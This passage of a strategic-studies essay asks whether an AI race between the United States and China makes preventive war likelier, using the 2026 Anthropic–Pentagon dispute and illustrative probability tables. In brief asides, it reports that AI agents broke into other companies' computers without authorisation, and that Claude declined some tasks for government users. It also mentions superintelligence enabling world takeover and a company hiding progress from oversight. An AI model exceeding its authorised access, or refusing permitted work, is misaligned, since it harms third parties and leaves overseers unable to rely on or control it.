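Even in 2021 Bremmer conceded that corporations are creations of the state, and that their servers, money and staff are on some government's territory. Stephen Walt, a realist scholar of international politics, replied that nation-states would remain dominant, as Khanna and Srinivasan report in *The Rise of Web3*.

The best new example in Bremmer's 2025 follow-up essay, "The Technopolar Paradox", is the war in Ukraine. Within days of the Russian invasion, Elon Musk's SpaceX sent Starlink satellite terminals, which kept Ukraine online. Months later, Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian ships. Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind.

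This is the strongest case of a company affecting a war. But Ukraine had no authority over an American company, and the United States, which had that authority, was not fighting. A government that was itself at war would probably do more than try to persuade the company.

The rest of the follow-up describes states taking back control. Washington banned exports of advanced chips, China reined in its technology companies, and even the most ambitious American founders found that frontier technology "can't scale without state support". Bremmer concludes that there are two poles, both of them countries. A handful of American companies have extraordinary influence over their government, while Chinese companies serve the Communist Party's goals.

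He worries that American technology leaders are capturing the state. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Companies that gain power this way help decide what an existing pole does, but they do not become an additional pole. Their influence could still matter a great deal for war and peace.

Bremmer also separates a global security order from an economic and a digital one. He considers the United States the undisputed leader of the security order because, as GZERO Media summarises his view, no other country can send forces to every part of the world. The companies' power is mostly in the digital order, while Copeland's theory is about the security order. Bremmer could therefore be right about the companies' influence even if they failed to restrain an attacker.

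The East India Company is a precedent for a company with real military power. It governed much of India and had more than 200,000 soldiers at the start of the nineteenth century, and the British government took over its territory and army in 1858. No AI company has territory or an army, so the East India Company would have come much closer to being a pole than Google does.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

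In 2026 Anthropic showed how far a company can resist the American government. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply its technology.

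Days later, on 27 February, the government took the opposite approach. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that governments had historically reserved the supply chain risk label for foreign adversaries.

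Anthropic sued, and the courts split because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation under the first law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority accepted that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

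In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

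Anthropic kept its two restrictions. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but on 19 November it listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record for any listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is roughly Britain's annual military spending. So a rich company can refuse the American military and survive, but Anthropic's protection came from American courts, and judges usually give a government more freedom during a war.

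The armed forces also still had AI after Anthropic's refusal. They continued to use Claude in the bombing campaign against Iran during the dispute, and The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that it was "deeply embedded" in their systems. By September the Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

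### An order that switched off a model

The clearest example of a state overriding a company came on 12 June, when Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers, and did so. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed to be worried about a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. It called the weakness minor and disagreed with the order.

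The government lifted the restrictions after more than two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. No American law required the company to get approval before releasing a model, but the government's existing power to control exports was enough to stop a commercial product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

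Segal worries that a company might cut off weaker states, but in June the American government cut off foreign users, and the company objected.

### The accord and the calls to slow down

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, appoint an outside auditor and form an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The government will not appoint the auditors or choose how they test the models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

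The accord can be read as a sign of company power, since six executives met with a president and promised to supervise themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

But Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* says the meeting followed suggestions from technology leaders to slow the pace of frontier AI or risk losing control of it. None of the four layers of controls limits that pace, and Trump has continued to support rapid development.

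Each American laboratory can pause its own training at will, which a Chinese company might not be able to do. But a pause by one American company would not slow the country much, because its competitors would carry on. A six-month pause by all of them would use up most of the roughly seven-month American lead, if Chinese developers kept up their pace without new American models to learn from. Companies that want everyone to slow down need a government to organise it, and the American government declined to do so in September.

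### Whether a company could decide a war

Under the working test, an actor counts as a power if its choice would change another great power's decision to start a war. A company has no army, and its offices are probably inside one of the warring countries, so it cannot threaten an exhausted winner. This means it has almost no effect on q, the victor's chance of being safe from everyone else. It could only affect p, the attacker's chance of winning, by helping one side or refusing to.

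Suppose an American president is considering a preventive war, and one company's AI raises the chance of winning from 0.42 to 0.50. As before, the chance of surviving by waiting is 0.45, and there are only two great powers. The president would call off the war only if it seemed more than 62.5% likely that the company would refuse to provide its AI and the government could not get around the refusal.

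A government has several ways around a refusal. Google, OpenAI and xAI also have Pentagon contracts, so their models may be nearly as good for the purpose. The armed forces would keep the copies they already run, since Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. The government might also force a company to deliver under the Defense Production Act, although Hegseth's proposal to use it was never tested in court.

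A refusal the company trained into the model would be harder to get around. The appeals court heard that Claude had declined some tasks for government users, and officials feared that this could lead to deaths during an operation. Replacing a supplier also takes time. The Pentagon needed about six months to plan and begin its move away from Anthropic, and a short war could be over sooner. The delay matters more for a country under surprise attack than for one starting a preventive war, which chooses the date and can change suppliers first.

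A company would find it even harder to help the other side than to refuse its own government. An American company that gave China its best model during a war would commit a crime, and the government could seize its offices and data centres. Chinese companies have even less freedom. Segal says their interests do not always match the state's, but that the Party is clearly in command.

By this test, no company is a pole today. A company could become an exception if it built an AI that gave it a decisive strategic advantage before its government noticed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think the first state or other actor to reach superintelligence might take over the world. Such a company would be stronger than everyone else, so it would not be an extra pole in a multipolar system.

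Leading AI companies seem unlikely to count as powers of their own, because they need huge data centres and a government can cut off the electricity. Anthropic and OpenAI also do not own most of the chips they use. But a government has to know that something is wrong before it can intervene, and the companies know the most about their own unreleased models. The federal review of advanced models that Trump ordered in June is voluntary, so a company trying to hide its progress could stay out of it.

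### Companies and the speed of a rival's rise

Companies have much more influence over how the balance of power changes than over a war already under way. Nvidia's possible sales of H200 chips to China are the best example, and the American companies' work on the Abu Dhabi campus is another.

Deals like these change w, the chance of surviving by waiting, and can raise it for one great power while lowering it for the other. If China gets more chips, it has less reason to fear falling hopelessly behind, so its w rises. American leaders may think their own position has worsened, which would lower their w. Whether a sale makes war more or less likely then depends on which government was closer to attacking.

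The government has a say in most of these decisions through its export rules, but open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall the copies once a company publishes them. Washington could have Fable 5 switched off in an evening because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.

A company can influence a trend without being a pole, just as having ASML does not make the Netherlands one. That influence could still bring a war closer, because a declining state would be reacting to a rival government's growing strength, even if that strength came from companies that were only trying to make money.

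### How rivals see American companies

Foreign governments might not distinguish between an American company and the American state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) give three reasons why the gap between companies and government matters less than it seems. The government can buy AI from independent companies, it may become more closely tied to them, and rivals may believe the ties are close even if they are not.

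Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that played the board game Go better than any human. They quote research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by a private company and Go has no direct military use. If Chinese researchers saw AlphaGo as a sign of American strength, they are very likely to take the same view of models that can find software vulnerabilities.

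One example is not much evidence about China's leaders. Military researchers in any country may exaggerate foreign technology because it helps them get funding. But the events of 2026 would give a Chinese analyst good reasons to see a close tie between American AI companies and their government. American forces used Claude against Iran, the government decided when Anthropic could offer its newest model, and six companies signed an accord with the president.

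Mistakes about this tie could push a country toward war or away from it. The table assumes two great powers, so China would attack if its chance of winning a war now were higher than its chance of surviving by waiting. The numbers are only illustrative.

| What Chinese leaders believe about American companies' AI | Chance of winning now (p) | Chance of surviving by waiting (w) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
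| The American armed forces will get little use from it | 0.46 | 0.50 | Wait |
| The armed forces will have it in a few years | 0.46 | 0.44 | Attack |
| The armed forces already have it | 0.40 | 0.44 | Wait |

The second row is the most dangerous. If the first row were true but Chinese leaders believed the second, they would start a war over a threat that did not exist. If they believed the third, they would be deterred by strength the United States did not have. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two of them could easily disagree about the balance of power and each expect to win.

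Leaders could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a company's independence. A Chinese official who followed the Anthropic case might conclude that American AI would refuse to fight, and so overrate China's chances of winning. That would be a serious error, because the Pentagon changed suppliers.

For the same reason, a company's promises are unlikely to reassure a rival government. Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons is weak evidence of what the United States will build if the Pentagon can use another company's model. Patell and Guest therefore aim most of their proposals at the American government.

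The companies could also cause a crisis by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into other companies' computers without authorisation. If an American laboratory's agents did this to a Chinese power company or military supplier, Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly whether it was a mistake or an attack, and many would probably assume Washington had ordered it.

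## What the two-power threshold implies for the United States and China

The United States and China are the only clear poles in both arms and AI. Unless Russia counts, no third state could save the loser of a war between them or threaten the winner, so q, the victor's chance of being safe from other powers, is close to 1. Copeland's argument then implies the lower attack threshold, and either government might choose war if it expected to decline, even if the two sides were equal. But the theory alone cannot show which of them is declining, and the calculation so far does not include a separate term for nuclear retaliation.

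### Which side is declining

China would be the declining state if its leaders came to believe that the American lead in AI was permanent. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese ones, and the gap is widening. China is also the weaker military power, but the weaker of only two powers may still attack. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war. In his chapter of Perry World House's collection, he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced decisive defeat in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

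The United States would be the declining state if its leaders believed that China was about to overtake it. This case is closer to Copeland's usual attacker, a leading state in decline. It also resembles Germany's fear of the more populous Russia before 1914, because China has four times as many people as the United States. Burdette and Demelash find that a war to keep an AGI monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one. This also suggests that the United States is the more likely attacker, since an American company seems more likely than a Chinese one to reach AGI first and give its government a monopoly to defend.

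The American case fits the theory better, but the evidence that the United States is declining in AI is weak. Chinese models lag by seven months, and the gap shows no clear trend. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China would also be odd if he expected China to pull ahead. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race. The case for American decline is stronger for the economy as a whole, but AI might restore the American lead there, which gives American leaders a reason to wait.

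The Chinese case fits the AI figures better, but there is little sign that Chinese leaders think their position is hopeless. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans win the race to AGI, steal what they can and then put the technology to better use. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, adds that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If the doubters are wrong, China might recognise the danger late and have little time to consider its response.

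Both governments could also believe that their own country was declining. Chinese officials might look mainly at chips, where China is far behind, while American officials look at factories, electricity and research papers. Each government would then give itself a low w (its chance of surviving by waiting), and either might attack.

The timing of the danger should depend on which state is declining. If it is China, the danger should be greatest while the American lead is growing and before American AI is good enough to defeat an attack. If it is the United States, the danger should be greatest after an American breakthrough, when Chinese developers are about to match it. The best evidence would therefore be which government becomes more aggressive as the gap changes. If the gap grew from seven months to two years and China became more willing to risk a crisis, that would support treating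 China as the declining state. If the gap shrank and Washington began to threaten Chinese data centres, that would support treating the United States as the declining state.

A Chinese government that feared a permanent gap would probably put its scarce chips into one state project and disperse or hide its nuclear forces. If Beijing lets its companies buy American chips and publish their models, it probably thinks it can safely wait. An American government that feared being overtaken would end the chip sales. At least one analyst has argued that Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first, but this is not American policy.

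### Adding nuclear retaliation to the calculation

A nuclear-armed rival can lose the fighting and still destroy the winner. Let r be the chance that the attacker survives nuclear retaliation, so that p now covers only the fighting. With only two powers, the attacker's chance of surviving through war is p × r. It attacks if

p × r > w, which is the same as p > w / r.

With w at 0.45 and r at 0.5, the attack threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.9. With r at 0.3, it rises to 1.5, and attacking is never worthwhile because no probability can exceed 1. The table gives the threshold for other values.

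| Chance of surviving by waiting (w) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | No attack pays | No attack pays |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 | No attack pays | No attack pays |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No attack pays |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

A state as strong as its rival has a p of 0.5, so it attacks only if r is more than twice w. If w is 0.45, it has to be more than 90% sure of surviving retaliation. Copeland's lower threshold is therefore of little use for analyzing an ordinary decline between two nuclear powers, because even a state much stronger than its rival would usually do better to wait.

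AI could change this result most by raising r or sharply lowering w. With w at 0.45 and r at 0.5, the threshold is 0.9. If AI improved an attacker's conventional forces enough to raise p from 0.5 to 0.8, the attacker would still be below the threshold. But if AI instead raised r to 0.95, the threshold would fall to about 0.47 and an equally matched state would attack. Halving w while r stayed at 0.5 would lower the threshold to 0.45, with the same result.

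The calculation also suggests why a state might fight to keep a monopoly on AGI. If AGI improved the monopolist's defences, its r would rise. If the monopolist expected its rival to have AGI within a year or two, its w might also be low. A state without AGI could have an equally low w, but its r would not have risen.

The United States would also start with an advantage, because China has far fewer nuclear warheads. An American attacker would have a better chance of surviving retaliation than a Chinese one, although that chance might still be very small. This is another reason to think the American case fits the theory better.

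### Whether AI could protect an attacker from retaliation

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to let a state attack a nuclear rival without facing retaliation. The attacker would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence against whatever weapons survived. Fearon thinks that even superintelligence couldn't achieve either unless it allowed something like mind control, and that a well-prepared state could find ways around either.

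A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could also add decoys to make the strike harder.

A hypothetical example shows how reliable such a strike would have to be. Suppose the defender has 300 launchers, the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, and the failures are independent. The attacker then has about a 5% chance of destroying all 300. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 74%. When one surviving launcher is enough to destroy the attacker, r is 0.05 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. With w at 0.45, the threshold would be about 0.61 if r is 0.74, but no attack would be worthwhile if r is 0.05. The attacker could not learn which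 value was right without starting the war.

Fearon points out that states already keep much of the equipment that controls nuclear weapons off ordinary networks and could isolate it further, so hacking it may not be easier than finding the weapons. A successful cyberattack would also probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

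A perfect defence looks even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap compared with interceptors. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, at least partly because of American missile defences. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into its rival's territory.

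Fearon's argument is strong, but it depends on the defender having enough time. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike against a country's existing forces more likely to succeed, and expects that country to respond with new weapons or better hiding places. Building submarines takes years, so if AI progress gave one side a large advantage within months, the other might not be able to respond in time. Fearon still doubts that leaders would plan an attack during that period, because they could not test it.

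He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues share this concern, and note that even unjustified fears of this kind could make governments quick to use force. They also criticise Fearon for giving little weight to superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can say clearly what it would do. They point out that viruses were dangerous even when people could hardly imagine them, before modern medicine. This is a fair reason not to treat r as fixed, but it doesn't give a government planning a war any way to estimate r.

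### Whether AI could make waiting hopeless

Nuclear weapons also raise w, because a state that can retaliate does not have to match its rival's economy to survive. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is very hard to invade because of its weapons. If China fell far behind in AI but still had a secure nuclear force, it might lose influence and trade without losing its independence.

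For w to become very low, Chinese leaders would have to believe that American AI threatened their state's survival. Patell and Guest call using an AI lead to destroy a rival's sovereignty "trampling". They say a rival might be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use one for trampling.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of trampling, and subtracting that from 1 gives a rough w, if we ignore every other danger in peacetime. If Chinese leaders gave each of the three a 50% chance, the chance of trampling would be 12.5% and w would be 0.875. At 80% each, the chance of trampling would be 51% and w would be 0.49. At 95% each, w would fall to about 0.14, and a China as strong as the United States would attack if it had more than a 28% chance of surviving retaliation. A government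 would have to be close to certain of all three before nuclear war looked safer than peace.

Leaders also do not have to believe that an American advantage would last. Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect to catch up later or to gain an advantage outside AI, and either expectation would raise w.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. They would also find it hard to justify a war against a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think governments might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this most likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

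In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case where w would be lowest. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and put survival first. They argue, without defending either assumption, that anyone who accepts both should expect an American superintelligence project to provoke an attack.

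On these assumptions, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals do not know what superintelligence would do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have less reason to race. The second is that the United States keeps its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think that the project's energy use, supply chains and staff would reveal it. The third is that China believes it has a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

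They add that spying creates a dilemma for the United States. If China can steal American models, it will keep up and the American effort will have achieved little. If China cannot steal them, it has a stronger reason to attack. They also cite a war game in which states that were behind in the race regularly went to war. Players in a game do not face real retaliation, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do.

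Katzke and Futerman's reasoning is good, but their conclusion is only as likely as its assumptions. Fearon's arguments about retaliation are direct evidence against a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. But leaders who believe the assumptions could attack even if the assumptions are false. The newsletter Import AI raises this problem when discussing *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of Burdette and Demelash's study. Advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI could become may help them prepare, but may also make them more likely to attack.

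### Limited strikes and sabotage

A state that would never start a major war might still try to slow its rival's AI programme. Mueller lists among the possible methods missile strikes, hacking, sabotage, assassination and threats against researchers. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines or the models themselves. None of these attacks is a major war in Copeland's sense, and most would not kill many people. They are closer to the provoked crises that he treats as an alternative to war.

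The calculation is different for a strike because the attacker does not have to defeat its rival. Suppose a declining state's chance of survival, w, is 0.45, and a successful strike would raise it to 0.7 by delaying the rival's programme. The strike has a 50% chance of working, and a failed strike leaves w unchanged. If the conflict does not escalate, the state's average chance of survival after striking is 0.575. If escalation means destruction, striking improves the state's chance of survival as long as the chance of escalation is below about 22%. For a strike with only a 20% chance of working, the chance of escalation must be below 10%.

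With p and r both at 0.5, the same state would have a 25% chance of surviving if it fought a major war, compared with 45% if it waited. So sabotage can still look worthwhile when a major war does not, especially to leaders who are optimistic about escalation.

Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to reason that the United States would not want a nuclear war either, so a limited strike might not lead to one. Mueller agrees that limited attacks are harder to deter than major wars, since they look safer and cheaper and the attacker may be able to hide its responsibility. But he notes that attacks small enough to hide are likely to do less damage, and that a small war can grow into a large one.

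The best-known proposal on this subject treats sabotage as a source of stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, compares the AI race to nuclear deterrence. It describes "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tried to dominate AI alone would face sabotage by its rivals and so would have less reason to try. The proposal is meant to keep w high for whichever state is behind, because that state could always stop the leader.

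For this to work, a state has to detect the rival's project, damage it badly enough and avoid starting a war. Detection is probably the easiest of the three. IAPS thinks American security is unlikely to be good enough to stop China from following technical progress inside American projects. Damage is harder, since American AI infrastructure is large and spread over many sites. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage.

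Mueller, who assessed the proposal for RAND with Rehman and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), later compared the problem to chess, where a losing player might happily give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A government that was behind in AI might accept the loss of its own data centres if the leader lost better ones. Threatening to respond in kind would then not deter it, and the leader would have to threaten something worse, which would be more likely to escalate the conflict and harder for the other side to believe.

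Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's approach also conflicts with protecting AI projects. If a state hardens its data centres, sabotage is less likely to succeed, but its rival can no longer be sure of stopping that state's bid for dominance. Mueller notes that making American AI deliberately vulnerable would be physically and politically difficult, because private companies own most of it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack.

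Relying on sabotage seems a bad way to keep the peace between nuclear powers. It may deter an open attempt at dominance, but it encourages each government to prepare attacks on the other's most valuable companies, which would be hard to tell apart from preparations for war. A policy that made each side's nuclear forces safer would protect w without this danger.

### Taiwan as a trigger

A war between the United States and China would probably begin with a crisis over something like Taiwan, not with an attack on AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its political status is already disputed.

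China would probably suffer more than the United States if Taiwan's chip factories stopped, but a Chinese government that cared only about a growing American lead might accept the loss. Its motive for war would be preventive even if it described the war as reunification.

AI could also affect the fighting. Fearon thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, but the United States could protect them by moving and hiding them, much as it protects its nuclear forces. He expects AI to favour defenders more often than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground.

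Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side offers to run a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more about the issue. Taiwan probably matters more to the Chinese government than to the American one, so China might take risks there that it would not take to destroy data centres in Texas.

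This makes Taiwan the most plausible route from an AI race to a major war. Each government could enter a crisis expecting the other to give way, and a major war could follow even if neither had passed the attack threshold. Mueller points out that during the fighting, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or put pressure on its leaders. Each would then have to judge whether the other's strikes were part of a limited war or the start of an attempt to disarm it.

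### What these works assume about the number of powers

Most of the research on preventive war over AI takes a race between two countries as its starting point.

| Work | Number of powers |
|---|---|
| Burdette and Demelash | A state and its rivals |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Mainly the United States and China, though any rival could carry out sabotage |
| Katzke and Futerman | Two players in their game, with Russia named as another possible attacker |
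| Fearon | Any states with secure nuclear weapons |
| Mueller | The United States and China, with remarks on other attackers |
| Patell and Guest | The United States and its adversaries |
| Rendall and colleagues | The United States and China |

Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland's book on preventive war and the Cuban missile crisis, but not for its claim about the number of powers. Neither they nor Mueller ask whether a third AI power would change their conclusions.

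In some cases the number of powers should make little difference. If r is lower than w, no state gains by attacking, however many powers there are. The number also matters little for sabotage, which leaves the attacker's forces intact, so a third power would have no exhausted winner to threaten. Copeland's distinction matters mainly if leaders believe they could survive retaliation, or that waiting would almost certainly destroy them. It also matters if a limited conflict has already become a conventional war and each government has to decide how much further to escalate.

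### Restraint and the US-China dialogue

A government can raise a rival's w by making its own success less frightening to that rival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to trample other countries even if AI gave it the power to. One difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to make a promise credible today might be trivial to a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Another, the type shift problem, is that American leaders could change their intentions, or a president who is sincere about restraint could be replaced by one who is not.

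Public promises alone would therefore not be enough. Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make trampling harder, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour, and limiting what the government can do with the model. They admit that no mechanism is likely to completely reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But a less certain rival needs less reassurance. In the rough calculation above, lowering China's estimate of American hostility from 95% to 50% would raise w from 0.14 to 0.55, even if its other two estimates stayed at 95%.

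In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's new weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. This would raise America's w, because a country that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first.

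The two governments could also agree not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, both get 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

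That result depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than racing. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, each government would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. Root (2026) used a series of games to study the same race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and found that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. A government can't use either model to estimate how likely its rival is to cheat, so an agreement would need some way to verify compliance.

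In 2025, Mueller recommended talks between the United States and China as a small way to make the status quo more acceptable to both. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese government's statement, which The Express Tribune covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

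The incident channel is probably the more useful of the two in the short term. After an accidental break-in by an American company's AI agents, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack, although the Chinese government would still have to believe them. The dialogue would do more to reduce the danger of preventive war if it led to commitments that each side could check, such as keeping AI away from the other's nuclear command systems. The September announcement included no such commitment.

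## What a credible third AI power would change

Suppose a third state, or a group of states acting as one, built models close to the frontier, made its own decisions, and had armed forces that could affect a war between the United States and China. In Copeland's theory this should make a preventive war less likely, but the effect on the attack calculation is more mixed. The third power could lower q, the chance that the winner of a war is safe from the remaining powers, which would discourage an attack. It could also raise or lower w, the declining state's chance of surviving by waiting, depending on whose side it took.

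### Neutral, allied and hostile newcomers

The table describes a declining state exactly as strong as its main rival, so its chance of winning, p, is 0.5. The numbers are illustrative.

| Third power | q | w | Attack threshold (w / q) | Chance of surviving through war (p × q) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Attack |
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.35 | Wait |
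| Allied with the declining state | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Wait |
| Hostile to the declining state | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.35 | Attack |

A neutral third power is Copeland's standard case. It neither helps nor hurts a state that waits, but it might turn against the exhausted winner of a war.

The ally does not threaten the winner, so q stays at 1. The ally prevents the war by slowing the decline, for example by sharing chips and models, so that peace looks safer than fighting.

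The hostile power threatens the winner as much as the neutral one does, but it also helps the rival grow. In the table it cuts w by a third and q by 30%, so the threshold is slightly lower than with two powers. A newcomer lowers the threshold whenever it reduces w by a larger percentage than q. If q falls to 0.7, the threshold drops only if w falls below about 0.32.

A hostile power might also fight beside the rival. If this reduced p from 0.5 to 0.4, the declining state's chance of surviving a war would be 0.28, slightly below the 0.30 it gets by waiting, so it would stay at peace. The most dangerous newcomer is therefore one that seems sure to strengthen the rival over the next ten years but unlikely to fight beside it this year.

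An ally can also make war more likely. If the ally in the table were willing to join an attack and raised p to 0.65, above the declining state's threshold of 0.60, the declining state would go to war. An alliance that applies only when a member is attacked avoids this problem, as long as the other side believes the restriction.

The calculation must also be done separately for each government, because an ally of one is usually hostile to the other. Russia, for example, is friendly to China, so it already gives Chinese leaders some hope if they wait and American leaders another reason to worry about the long run.

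Nuclear retaliation would still matter more than any of this. If the attacker has only a 50% chance of surviving retaliation, every threshold in the table doubles. No attack is then worthwhile with a neutral or allied third power, and the thresholds in the other two cases are about 0.9. Motin, writing on three-power systems, points out that a state that used most of its nuclear weapons against one rival might have too few left to deter the other. This would lower q for any state considering a nuclear war, but it also gives all three powers a reason to build more weapons.

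### The years before the newcomer arrives

Once a third power exists, it restrains an attacker. Before then, expecting it to emerge can encourage an attack. A declining state can be patient partly because it can still go to war later if its fears come true, and a new power might take that option away.

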